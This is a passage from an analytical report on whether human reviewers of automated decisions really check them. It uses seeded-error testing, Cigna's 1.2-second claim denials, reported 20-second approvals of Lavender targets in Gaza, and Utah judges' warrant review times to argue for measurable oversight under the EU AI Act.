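The alternative is a performance test, which measures oversight by the share of errors that approvers catch. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should, and correctly override bad decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, and keep the one that works best.

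A performance test could also help set a review time. The benefits office could test its officers at 126 seconds per claim and again at nine minutes. If they caught 40% of errors in 126 seconds and 92% in nine minutes, the office could justify choosing nine minutes without relying on anyone's opinion of what is "sufficient". If they caught 40% either way, more time would not help, and the office would have to look at what the officers can see on the screen.

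### Why the override rate is not enough

An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious. But a rate above zero is hard to interpret as a measure of performance, because it doesn't distinguish between overriding a wrong output and overriding a correct one.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 proposals and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. One group of reviewers catches half the errors and leaves every correct proposal alone, so it overrides 100 proposals. A second group overrides 1% of proposals at random, without reading them. That is also 100 proposals, but on average only two of them will be errors.

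| | Reviewers who catch half the errors | Reviewers who override 1% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 2 |
| Errors approved | 100 | 198 |
| Correct proposals overturned | 0 | 98 |
| Wrong final decisions | 100 | 296 |

The random reviewers leave the office worse off than it would be with no reviewers, when it would make 200 wrong decisions. Yet both groups override 1% of decisions. The Polish job centre clerks rejected just under 1 in 100 of the computer's choices, so judging by that figure alone, they could have resembled either group.

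To tell them apart, the office must know which of the 10,000 proposals were wrong. It could have an expert decide all the cases again, at great expense, or insert some errors itself.

### Twenty-nine seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to test whether approvers catch it. The office might take a claim that is in order, prepare a copy in which the system has counted one wage twice, and send it to an officer along with the day's other work. Because the office knows the right answer, it can count how many seeded errors the officers reject and how many they approve. (Laboratories that screen cervical smears take a different route and rescreen slides that someone has already read.)

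AESIA recommends something similar, called "forced error". The provider builds a mode into the software that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before the system goes into service and when training staff. In the insulin example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor passes by noticing the problem, marking the proposal as wrong and entering the correct dose. Many override buttons would allow only a weaker test, because rejecting the proposal would not show that the doctor knew why it was wrong.

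AESIA doesn't say how many forced errors are enough. Suppose the office wants to show that its officers catch at least 90% of errors. If their true catch rate were 90% or lower, the chance that they would catch *n* forced errors in a row would be at most 0.9ⁿ. With ten errors, that is about 35%, so a perfect score would prove little. It first falls below 5% with 29 errors, where it is 4.7%. If the officers catch all 29, the office can therefore say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors of this type.

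With a single miss, the test no longer shows the target catch rate. The office can allow for misses by planning a larger test from the start, with 46 seeded errors if it permits one miss and 61 if it permits two. Stricter targets also require more seeded errors. If none are missed, it takes 59 to show a catch rate of at least 95% and 299 to show at least 99%.

A competent team can easily fail the 29-error test. A team that catches 95% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 (0.95²⁹). An inspector should therefore treat a failure as a reason to test further, and use a larger sample if the consequences are serious.

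If ten officers share the 29 cases, each sees about three. An officer who catches only half of all errors has a 12.5% chance of catching three out of three, so the test gives some information about the team but little about any one officer. The office must also count correct proposals that officers reject, as well as errors they miss, because an officer who rejected every proposal would catch all 29 errors but stop the system from doing anything useful.

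### Objections to testing

Langer and colleagues expect performance tests to be expensive. Someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to plan and interpret the studies, one study is often not enough, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether a deployer should test again after each software update or change of staff. As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running a performance test if the checklist gives no clear answer. For Article 14, a checklist might give no clear answer most of the time.

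A simple seeding exercise should take less work than a research study, but the amount depends on how realistic it is. If the system errs in 2% of cases, a realistic test with 29 errors needs 1,450 cases. At nine minutes each, these would take one officer about 218 hours, or 31 working days of seven hours. The office could save most of that time by mixing the 29 errors with only 29 correct cases, but the officers would soon notice that half of the proposals were wrong and would read more carefully than usual. Placing the errors in the normal queue keeps the test realistic and adds little work, because the officers would have to review the other 1,421 cases anyway.

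Planting errors in the live queue can do real harm, however, so AESIA wants the forced-error mode to work only in test environments. If a doctor approved a planted wrong dose, the patient might receive it. The danger seems easier to contain in a benefits office, which could invent the claimant, so that no one loses money, or program the system to block any decision on a planted case. The Dutch data protection authority's suggestion of "mystery shopping" also makes most sense if reviewers don't know which cases are tests.

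AESIA's restriction makes the test safer but less informative about ordinary work. Doctors in a test environment know they are being examined, and presumably look harder than they would on a normal day. A good score therefore shows only that they can catch the errors with the information and time available. A bad score is more informative, because they failed even when they had reason to be on their guard.

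Unrealistic errors are a harder problem. Test writers can include only mistakes they have thought of, and they may choose obvious ones, such as an aid payment far out of line with a family's income. The system's real mistakes may be subtler, or of a type nobody has discovered. The office could reduce the problem by reusing errors found through appeals and complaints, but the 90% would still apply only to errors like those in the test.

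For some failures, there is no clear right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at the same time. A test designer would have to choose a definition before planting an unfair decision. Discrimination may also be invisible in a single case. If a tool rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men, each rejection can look reasonable to the manager who reviews it.

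These objections don't make a checklist a better measure of whether people catch errors, but they do suggest that a regulator should ask how an organisation chose its test cases before accepting its score.

### What a record must contain to count as evidence

A performance test measures how often reviewers catch errors in general. A claimant whose payment has stopped may want to know whether the officer who approved the decision could have prevented it. Answering that requires looking at the records of the case.

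Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it assigns those events to the relevant legal categories, which Janssen calls typing, and contains the relation between events on which the answer depends. Examples of these questions are whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person's delegated authority was valid when they used it, and whether a human was able to intervene.

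Janssen illustrates this with two AI agents at one firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read a file, that the second sent a message, and that both had permission. It doesn't show whether the message gave the traders any confidential information from the file. To show that, the record must identify the file as confidential and the trading desk as a forbidden destination for its contents, and must trace the content from one to the other.

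Janssen requires the record to show whether a human could intervene, including what authority the person had when the decision was made and how long they had to use it. A typical log entry in the benefits office might contain a claim number, the word "approved", a user name and the time 10:42. An inspector couldn't tell from this whether the officer's account had permission to reject the proposal, when the case appeared on the screen, or whether the payment would have stopped at 10:43 anyway. Protecting the log against tampering would prove that nobody had altered the entry, but it wouldn't add the missing information.

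*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, what the doctor saw, which confidence score the system displayed, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and what other information was available. These further details would let an inspector reconstruct the information density as well as the review time. They would also be useful for approvals, where there is usually more doubt about whether anyone looked.

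Janssen argues that a log without this structure can't serve as evidence under Article 14 of the AI Act that effective oversight was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires records in this form. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and a bare log may satisfy at least part of that duty. Janssen also presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient. A record may have the right structure and still be incomplete or false, and the person it describes may have been incompetent.

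The proposal is still untested. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of specialists in fields such as data protection and auditing answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel gets a plain log, another gets the log with the connections between events, and the third gets the connections and the legal categories. If the panel with the plain log does about as well as the third panel on questions that depend on connections, the condition is wrong or trivial. Panel members may answer that they cannot tell, so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. Janssen had not recruited anyone when the report appeared in July 2026.

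Janssen requires the time window for intervention to be "usable" but doesn't define how long that is. A complete record would show that the benefits officer had permission to reject the proposal, saw a one-page summary without the bank statements, and had 126 seconds before the next claim. The inspector would still have to decide whether that was enough, ideally using test results that show how many errors officers catch under those conditions.

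## Approvals timed in seconds: Cigna's claim denials and reported target approvals in Gaza

Organisations that log review times seldom publish them. Review times at the American health insurer Cigna became public in March 2023, when the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal company documents. According to these documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

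That adds up to 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, which one doctor working 40 hours a week could have done in two and a half weeks. At 126 seconds per claim, the time available to the imaginary benefits officer, the same denials would have taken 10,500 hours, or about 33 doctors working full-time for the two months.

### How PxDx denies a claim

The denials went through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A bill from a clinic or laboratory lists the patient's procedure and the diagnosis that was the reason for it. PxDx checks the diagnosis against Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna can approve the claim automatically. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

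Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed these denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which is a fifth of a second per claim.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the denials. He had persistent bone pain, his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

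Small claims like this one explain why the reviews were so short. According to former executives, the usual process for denying a claim, in which a nurse screens it and a medical director then reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore paid many cheap claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denied claim, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so the change would save money only if doctors spent almost no time on each denial. If the law had forced Cigna to review every file properly, it might well have gone back to paying for the test without review.

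### What the two sides told the court

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for six named patients, relies on a California regulation that requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" investigation of each claim. On the complaint's reading, medical directors must therefore examine patient records, review coverage policies and use their expertise. It lists what they might find in a file, such as related injuries, earlier operations, the order of events and any complications, little of which is clear from the procedure and diagnosis on a bill.

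The regulation sets no review time. It implies a minimum only through what it requires the reviewer to read, as does the European duty to consider all relevant data.

Cigna says the lawsuit rests on a misunderstanding. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) described PxDx as a way to check whether a patient's plan covers specific treatments. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

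Cigna gives its fullest account of the doctors' work in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarised its case. Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. It says they could do this efficiently because the policies were based on peer-reviewed research. Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other figure in the report.

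The number of denials gives a rough check. A company spreadsheet credits the medical director who signed van Terheyden's first denial with 121,000 PxDx cases in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, or 328 working hours at eight hours a day. Even if this doctor did nothing else, the average could not have exceeded ten seconds per case without overtime. (Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the spreadsheet counts denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it.)

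At an ordinary reading speed, a doctor reads about 40 words in ten seconds and five in 1.2 seconds. Cigna could fairly reply that doctors don't need to reread a policy they know well, and that they can scan a batch of similar claims faster than they can open each one. But Cigna's own list of what the doctors reviewed doesn't include the patient's medical record. The two sides disagree much more about how long the doctors looked than about whether they opened the file.

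Two former Cigna doctors also told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. If so, the doctors' screens showed a lot of information but left out facts they might have needed, and they could not have found those facts by looking at the same screens for longer.

### The ruling of March 2025

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients had made two claims under the federal law on employee benefits and one under California's law against unfair competition.

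| Legal claim | Dismissed for | Allowed to proceed for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the denied benefits | All six patients | Nobody |
| Breach of Cigna's duty to act in plan members' interests | Three patients | Three patients |
| Unfair competition under California law | Four patients | Two patients |

The claim for benefits failed because the patients had not identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. Three patients also lost their other claims because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not processed their bills, and the patients offered no evidence that it had. A fourth patient brought the California claim too late.

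The patients alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected this argument, holding that a plan with this term does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This reasoning would also apply if the doctor waited a minute before pushing it.

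Review time matters more to the California claim. The state's Health and Safety Code lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that Cigna's doctors allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm" when they spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. He drew this conclusion from the time alone, but didn't say how many seconds would be enough. He also didn't decide whether Cigna had met the "thorough, fair, and objective" standard, because the California claim could proceed on the other ground.

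Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim. Drozd therefore assumed, rather than found, that their account of the reviews was true, including the 1.2-second figure. Cigna can still disprove that account.

By August 2026 two named patients remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Rentsch's California claim came too late, so the California claim now seems to depend on Dababneh. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers have questioned several of its witnesses. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone with a PxDx denial, with Cigna's reply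 due in January 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Lawyers in a similar Connecticut case are sharing the questioning of Cigna's witnesses. The documents and testimony may show how Cigna measured its doctors' review times.

### California's Senate Bill 1120

California has since made its rule on physicians more specific. Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use artificial intelligence, an algorithm or another software tool to help judge whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other competent professional must make that decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

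This rule sets out what the approver must consider. PxDx, as the former employees describe it, would almost certainly break the rule, because a doctor who never opens a file cannot consider the history in it. Cigna's position that PxDx isn't an algorithm would probably not help, since the law also covers other software tools, and it applies to reviews after treatment as well as before. But the words "as applicable" leave some room for argument, since an insurer might say that a patient's history has no bearing on a routine blood test.

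The law sets no minimum review time. The section it amends sets deadlines for insurers, such as 30 days for a decision about care the patient has already received, but a doctor who decides in two seconds meets them.

Senate Bill 1120 requires insurers to open the tool to state inspection, describe its use and oversight in their written policies, and review its performance periodically. It doesn't require them to log how long each doctor spent or which documents they opened. An inspector could therefore study the list of procedures and diagnoses, but might have no record of whether the doctor who signed a particular denial had looked at the patient's history. The figures on Cigna's doctors came from documents the company kept for its own purposes.

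### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets for air strikes. They said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer described doing this dozens of times a day and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval".

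The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from officers' recollections. No log or count of approvals is public, so people outside the military can't check the figure in the way they can partly check Cigna's.

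If the testimony is right, the officers took about 17 times as long as Cigna's doctors on average. The extra time did little good, because they reportedly used it to check that the target was a man. They assumed that the militants were men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A man listed by mistake, for example because he had the same name as a militant or used a phone that once belonged to one, would pass the check.

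The officers also said they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Suppose it proposes 1,000 people, of whom 100 are mistakes, and ten of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only that each target is male would reject those ten and approve the other 90, even if each check took two minutes.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The negotiators' mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Their draft of May 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", an open standard much like "meaningful" in data protection law. The draft includes limits on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, but no minimum review time for the person who approves an attack.

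The draft might not cover a system like Lavender, because it describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the officers, Lavender only proposed targets for humans to approve and attack. A twenty-second approval could therefore keep a system outside the rules, just as a company might hope to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by employing someone to click "confirm".

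### What can be inferred from a short review

If opening and reading a file takes at least a minute, and the logged time covers the whole review, then a doctor who decided in two seconds did not read the file.

Some reviews can be very short even when the average is not, as in the ICO's recruitment example, but an average as low as Cigna's means that few reviews were long. If a share *p* of the reviews lasted a minute or longer, the average must be at least 60 × *p* seconds. With an average of 1.2 seconds, *p* was at most 2%. Of 300,000 denials, at least 294,000 therefore got less than a minute, however the doctors divided their time.

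A minimum review time would also have to apply to each claim rather than each batch. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. If a law required every approval to last at least 60 seconds, and the insurer's software counted a batch as one approval, the doctors in ProPublica's report would comply on average without changing anything. The software would have to show the doctor one claim at a time for the log to be a useful record of how long each review took.

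A long review time doesn't prove that anyone read the file, and van Terheyden's appeal shows that even reading the records isn't enough. The second Cigna doctor's letter referred to the records' contents, so someone had presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds looking at them. The independent reviewer still rejected the doctor's conclusion.

### When the rule is simple

A very short review might be harmless if the software applies a rule that requires no judgement. Medicare and Medicaid, America's public health insurance programmes, use a system that automatically stops improper payments on wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. If a bill lacks a valid code, a doctor who studied it for ten minutes would reach the same conclusion as the software.

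The PxDx rule is also simple, and the software can follow it perfectly and still deny a claim Cigna should have paid. Cigna's list may leave out a good reason for a test. Specialists could discover this by studying the list once, for as long as they need, and correcting it would fix every later claim of that type. But the clinic may also have entered the wrong diagnosis, or the patient may need the test for an unusual reason. A reviewer would have to open the file or call the clinic to find that out, so spending two minutes instead of 1.2 seconds on the same two codes would not help.

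How often this happens is hard to tell from appeals. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, but gives no source for the figure. Even if both figures are correct, appeals would overturn only about 4% of all denials, or 12,000 of the 300,000. The error rate among the denials that weren't appealed could be much lower than 80%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it is unlikely to be zero.

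Cigna could have estimated the error rate with less of its doctors' time than the denials took. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen denials for ten minutes each, with the full file, would have taken about 67 hours, compared with 100 hours for signing all 300,000. If 4% of the denials were wrong, a sample of that size would give an estimated range of roughly 2% to 6%. Cigna could then have judged whether its list was good enough to rely on. Sampling would not have satisfied the California law, which requires a qualified person to decide each denial, and it would not have helped wrongly denied patients outside the sample.

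## Judges approving search warrants: how long they take and how much they are given to read

A judge who decides whether the police may search someone's home doesn't work for the police, usually has legal training, and is free to refuse. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, worked for the company that saved money when they denied a claim. The judge considers applications individually, with no AI system proposing an answer. If judges also approve almost everything within minutes, automation can't be the only cause of hasty review.

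The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a search warrant. A police officer must show it in a sworn statement called an affidavit. Roughly, the affidavit must give a sensible person reason to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the police will find evidence of it in a particular place. The warrant may not allow a broader search than the affidavit justifies. For example, an officer with grounds to look for a large stolen television may not search small drawers.

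Probable cause has no fixed threshold. When a 1982 survey asked 166 judges how much certainty it requires, the most common answer was 50%, but answers ranged from 10% to 90%. The person whose home the police want to search usually doesn't know about the application and can't dispute it. Later challenges seldom succeed. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, courts excluded physical evidence in only 0.69% of cases.

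### Thirty-three thousand applications in Utah

In Utah, police officers apply for most warrants through an electronic system called e-Warrants. The officer fills in a template and submits it, and the judge on duty gets a text or email. The system records, to the second, when the judge first opens the affidavit and when they approve or deny the application.

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed these records for 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. They also had the text of most approved affidavits, but not of the denied ones, which state agencies delete within months.

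| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges reviewed 3,684 applications, or 11%, in a minute or less. Of the applications that were not withdrawn, they approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually, since officers can correct an application and resubmit it.

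The median approval took 170 seconds, compared with the 126 seconds available to the imaginary benefits officer and the 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's doctors. The electronic system doesn't seem to explain the speed, because researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985 found a median of 132 seconds.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can deny an application after finding one essential element missing but has to find all of them to approve it. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Part of the difference may be paperwork, because the recorded time includes the time a judge spends giving a reason for the denial.

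### The reading-time floor

The median approved affidavit has 979 words. To judge whether 2 minutes and 50 seconds is enough for that, one can calculate a reading-time floor, the shortest time in which a person could read the whole document and check the facts in it:

floor = (number of words ÷ reading speed) + (number of facts to check × time per check)

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The 240 words a minute used for the benefits officer is this figure, rounded. At 238 words a minute, a 1,000-word warrant application takes 4 minutes and 12 seconds to read.

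Suppose the judge also makes five checks, such as whether the address is the same throughout and whether the officer connects each item sought with the crime. If we assume each check takes ten seconds, the minimum review time rises by 50 seconds to 5 minutes and 2 seconds.

The median approval took 82 seconds less than a judge would need just to read a 1,000-word affidavit. Judges gave three-quarters of their approvals within 5 minutes and 13 seconds, which is close to the minimum time for both reading and checking an affidavit of that length. Many affidavits are shorter, so the share of approvals that were too fast may be well below three-quarters, and each approval has to be compared with the minimum time for its own affidavit. de Figueiredo and colleagues compared review time with length for individual affidavits, using reading speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute, and concluded that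 judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the approved ones.

The result depends heavily on the reading speed, and on whether the judge has to read everything:

| Reading speed (words a minute) | All 1,000 words | Only the facts (465 words, the median) |
|---|---|---|
| 238 | 4:12 | 1:57 |
| 350 | 2:51 | 1:20 |
| 450 | 2:13 | 1:02 |
| 650 | 1:32 | 0:43 |

At 350 words a minute, a judge could read the whole application in almost exactly the median approval time. Law students read court opinions considerably faster than lay readers, and judges may be faster still, but nobody has rigorously measured how fast judges read. Practice can increase reading speed only so far. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have several "gears" for reading, beyond reading a text and scanning it. So a judge who covers 650 words a minute is probably scanning for particular details.

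An inspector who wants to prove that a judge didn't read an affidavit in full should assume a fast reading speed. At 650 words a minute, the inspector would flag the approval of a 1,000-word affidavit only if it took less than 92 seconds, and could be fairly confident that the judge hadn't read it all. At 238 words a minute, the inspector would also flag judges who read fast. At either speed, taking longer than the minimum does little to prove that a judge read the affidavit.

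### Skipping to the facts

Judges told the researchers that they don't need to read every word of an affidavit. About half of a typical one is standard wording, a formal request and the "hero statement", in which the officer describes their own training and experience. If the decision depends only on the facts of the case, only the other half is relevant to it.

The typical approval takes long enough for a judge to read the facts. An ordinary reader needs just under two minutes for the median 465 words of facts, which leaves 53 seconds of the median approval time for checks. In the 57 seconds available for the fastest tenth of approvals, the same reader would get through about 226 words, less than half of that median.

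A judge who stops reading after finding enough evidence for probable cause may miss a later paragraph that weakens it. The officer must also justify each item and place listed in the warrant, and a judge who hasn't read everything may approve a search of the whole house on evidence that only justifies searching the garage.

Judges who read the facts closely should take longer over longer statements of fact, but the correlation between length and review time was only 0.066, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure may understate how attentive judges were, because the data still included reviews logged at many hours, and a few files left open overnight can hide a relationship in the rest. When de Figueiredo and colleagues controlled for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, each additional 600 words went with about one more minute of review, a pace about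 two and a half times the ordinary reading speed.

The clearest cases are the 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. Their affidavits were about as long as the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time "no-knock" warrant, which lets the police enter without announcing themselves. The affidavit was nearly 2,700 words long and dense with facts. An ordinary reader would need over eleven minutes to read it. To finish it in 46 seconds, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute.

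### What the log gets wrong

Logged review times usually overstate how long judges spend reading, because they include opening the file, editing the warrant and anything else the judge does while the page is open. The longest review in Utah's data, which ended in a denial, was logged at 181,774 minutes, or 126 days, and presumably the judge was not reading for all of that time. This error makes the short times stronger evidence of quick reading, because the actual reading must have taken even less time than the log shows.

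The log can also understate review time. Some judges reported that the software logged them out mid-review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would leave out their earlier reading. The researchers found no sign of this, but concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown it. Judges may also occasionally speak to the officer before deciding, and the recorded time would not include a conversation that took place before the judge opened the file.

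Measured review times depend on when timing starts. According to Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment*, an earlier newspaper analysis found that Utah judges approved half of electronic warrants in ten minutes or less. That analysis apparently timed from the officer's request, so it included the time before a judge opened the file. Judges gave half of their approvals within 2 minutes and 50 seconds of opening the file.

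The choice of average also matters. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), Utah's judiciary said its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. It also said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the researchers' data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made the corrections it suggested. An average of 12 minutes is consistent with a median of three. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine applications and 93 minutes on a tenth, the mean is 12 minutes and the median is three.

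In the Utah records, a few very long reviews raised the mean sharply. The mean for all 33,465 reviews was 22 minutes and 45 seconds, but it fell to 9 minutes and 3 seconds after the researchers removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours. Utah Public Radio reported a similarly skewed average of about eight minutes for nearly 9,400 approvals from a single year, although nearly 60% took less than three. The judiciary could answer the criticism much better by publishing its median and the share of reviews under a minute.

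### What can be said for the judges

Leaving out requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds, to 3 minutes and 11 seconds. Judges and others who saw early results had suggested that easy cases were bringing the times down. The blood-test requests are short and similar, and they are urgent because the body breaks down the alcohol. Judges approved them in a median of 1 minute and 58 seconds.

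Counting only first submissions raises the median approval time by just three seconds, so the short times don't seem to be due to judges spending less time on applications they might already have seen. Similar affidavits don't seem to explain the short times either. Officers sometimes submit several nearly identical ones for different suspects, and a judge can reasonably read the first and skim the others. But affidavits with no close counterpart took slightly less time, with a median of 2 minutes and 38 seconds, perhaps partly because they were a little shorter.

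Judges spent about 13 seconds less per approval for each year they had served. Former criminal defence lawyers, who should know where to look for a weak warrant, were more than two minutes faster than other judges. Both results could reflect expert efficiency, but they could also reflect judges growing careless with repetition or senior judges choosing shifts with simpler applications. The data can't separate these explanations. Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, which is a large difference if they are all simply efficient.

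Screening by a prosecutor may improve an application before a judge sees it, but it doesn't explain the short reviews. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank, notes that prosecutors or police supervisors screen some requests but don't have to. If judges were relying on this screening, they should have approved screened applications faster, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference among approvals. When they included denied and withdrawn applications, the ones a lawyer had reviewed took nearly two minutes longer, probably because lawyers tend to get involved in complicated cases.

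The 98% approval rate might also reflect good applications. Officers don't want to waste time on requests that judges will refuse, and they learn what judges expect. This may explain much of the rate, as de Figueiredo and colleagues accept, but they couldn't test it because they had no independent measure of which applications deserved approval. Some judges approved nearly everything while others in the same district approved less than 80%. This doesn't prove that the lenient judges were wrong, because the judges may not have seen the same mix of applications. Officers said they sometimes held an application back until a judge they preferred came on duty.

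### Mistakes in approved warrants

The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approvals and 40 approvals that had taken a minute or less. Most of the 231 seemed justified, but several were based on very weak evidence. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat asked for DNA samples from two people without explaining what the DNA would show.

A judge spent 39 seconds on another application, to search the contents of a phone. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the judge's warrant repeated the mistake. It authorised the police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector", without saying whose phone it was. The affidavit contained only four sentences of facts, which a person can read in 39 seconds, but the judge apparently did not compare the warrant with them. The minimum review time must therefore allow for this kind of check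 as well as for reading.

Judges see only what the officer writes, so a longer review would not catch every problem. In 2020 a judge in Louisville, Kentucky, reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. One was for the home of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead during the raid. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, investigations later showed that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. A judge who read every word might have noticed how little evidence supported a no-knock entry, but could not have recognised a plausible lie from the text alone.

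The researchers don't report an error rate for either sample, so we can't tell whether fast approvals were wrong more often than slow ones. Utah's courts objected to a proposal to make judges show that they had read the warrants, saying there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's constitutional rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). At least one warrant, the iPhone warrant, was too broad on its face, though the mistake was probably harmless. It is still unknown how many improper searches result from hasty review.

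### Why the researchers don't want a timer

De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that it would work to have the system refuse approvals given before the minimum reading time. A timer would make officers wait longer, but judges could let it run out without reading, as the hiring manager could with a sixty-second minimum. The log would also become less useful, because it would no longer show the short times that now reveal unread affidavits.

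The researchers would rather have other judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers review a selection of past decisions, or have a second judge review a randomly chosen hour of decisions live. Judges get little feedback, and probably don't learn whether a search they approved found anything. The researchers also suggest that judges look at their own review times. The judges they spoke to were shocked that a review could ever take less than a minute.

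A court could use the floor to choose some decisions for such an audit, starting with long affidavits that a judge approved in seconds. It would also need to choose others at random, because a judge who leaves the page open for ten minutes without reading it will not fall below the floor.

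## Cervical smear screening: a legal limit on how many slides one person may review

American law limits how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day. The limit doesn't set a minimum time for any single review, but it stops a laboratory from giving one person several hundred slides to screen in that time.

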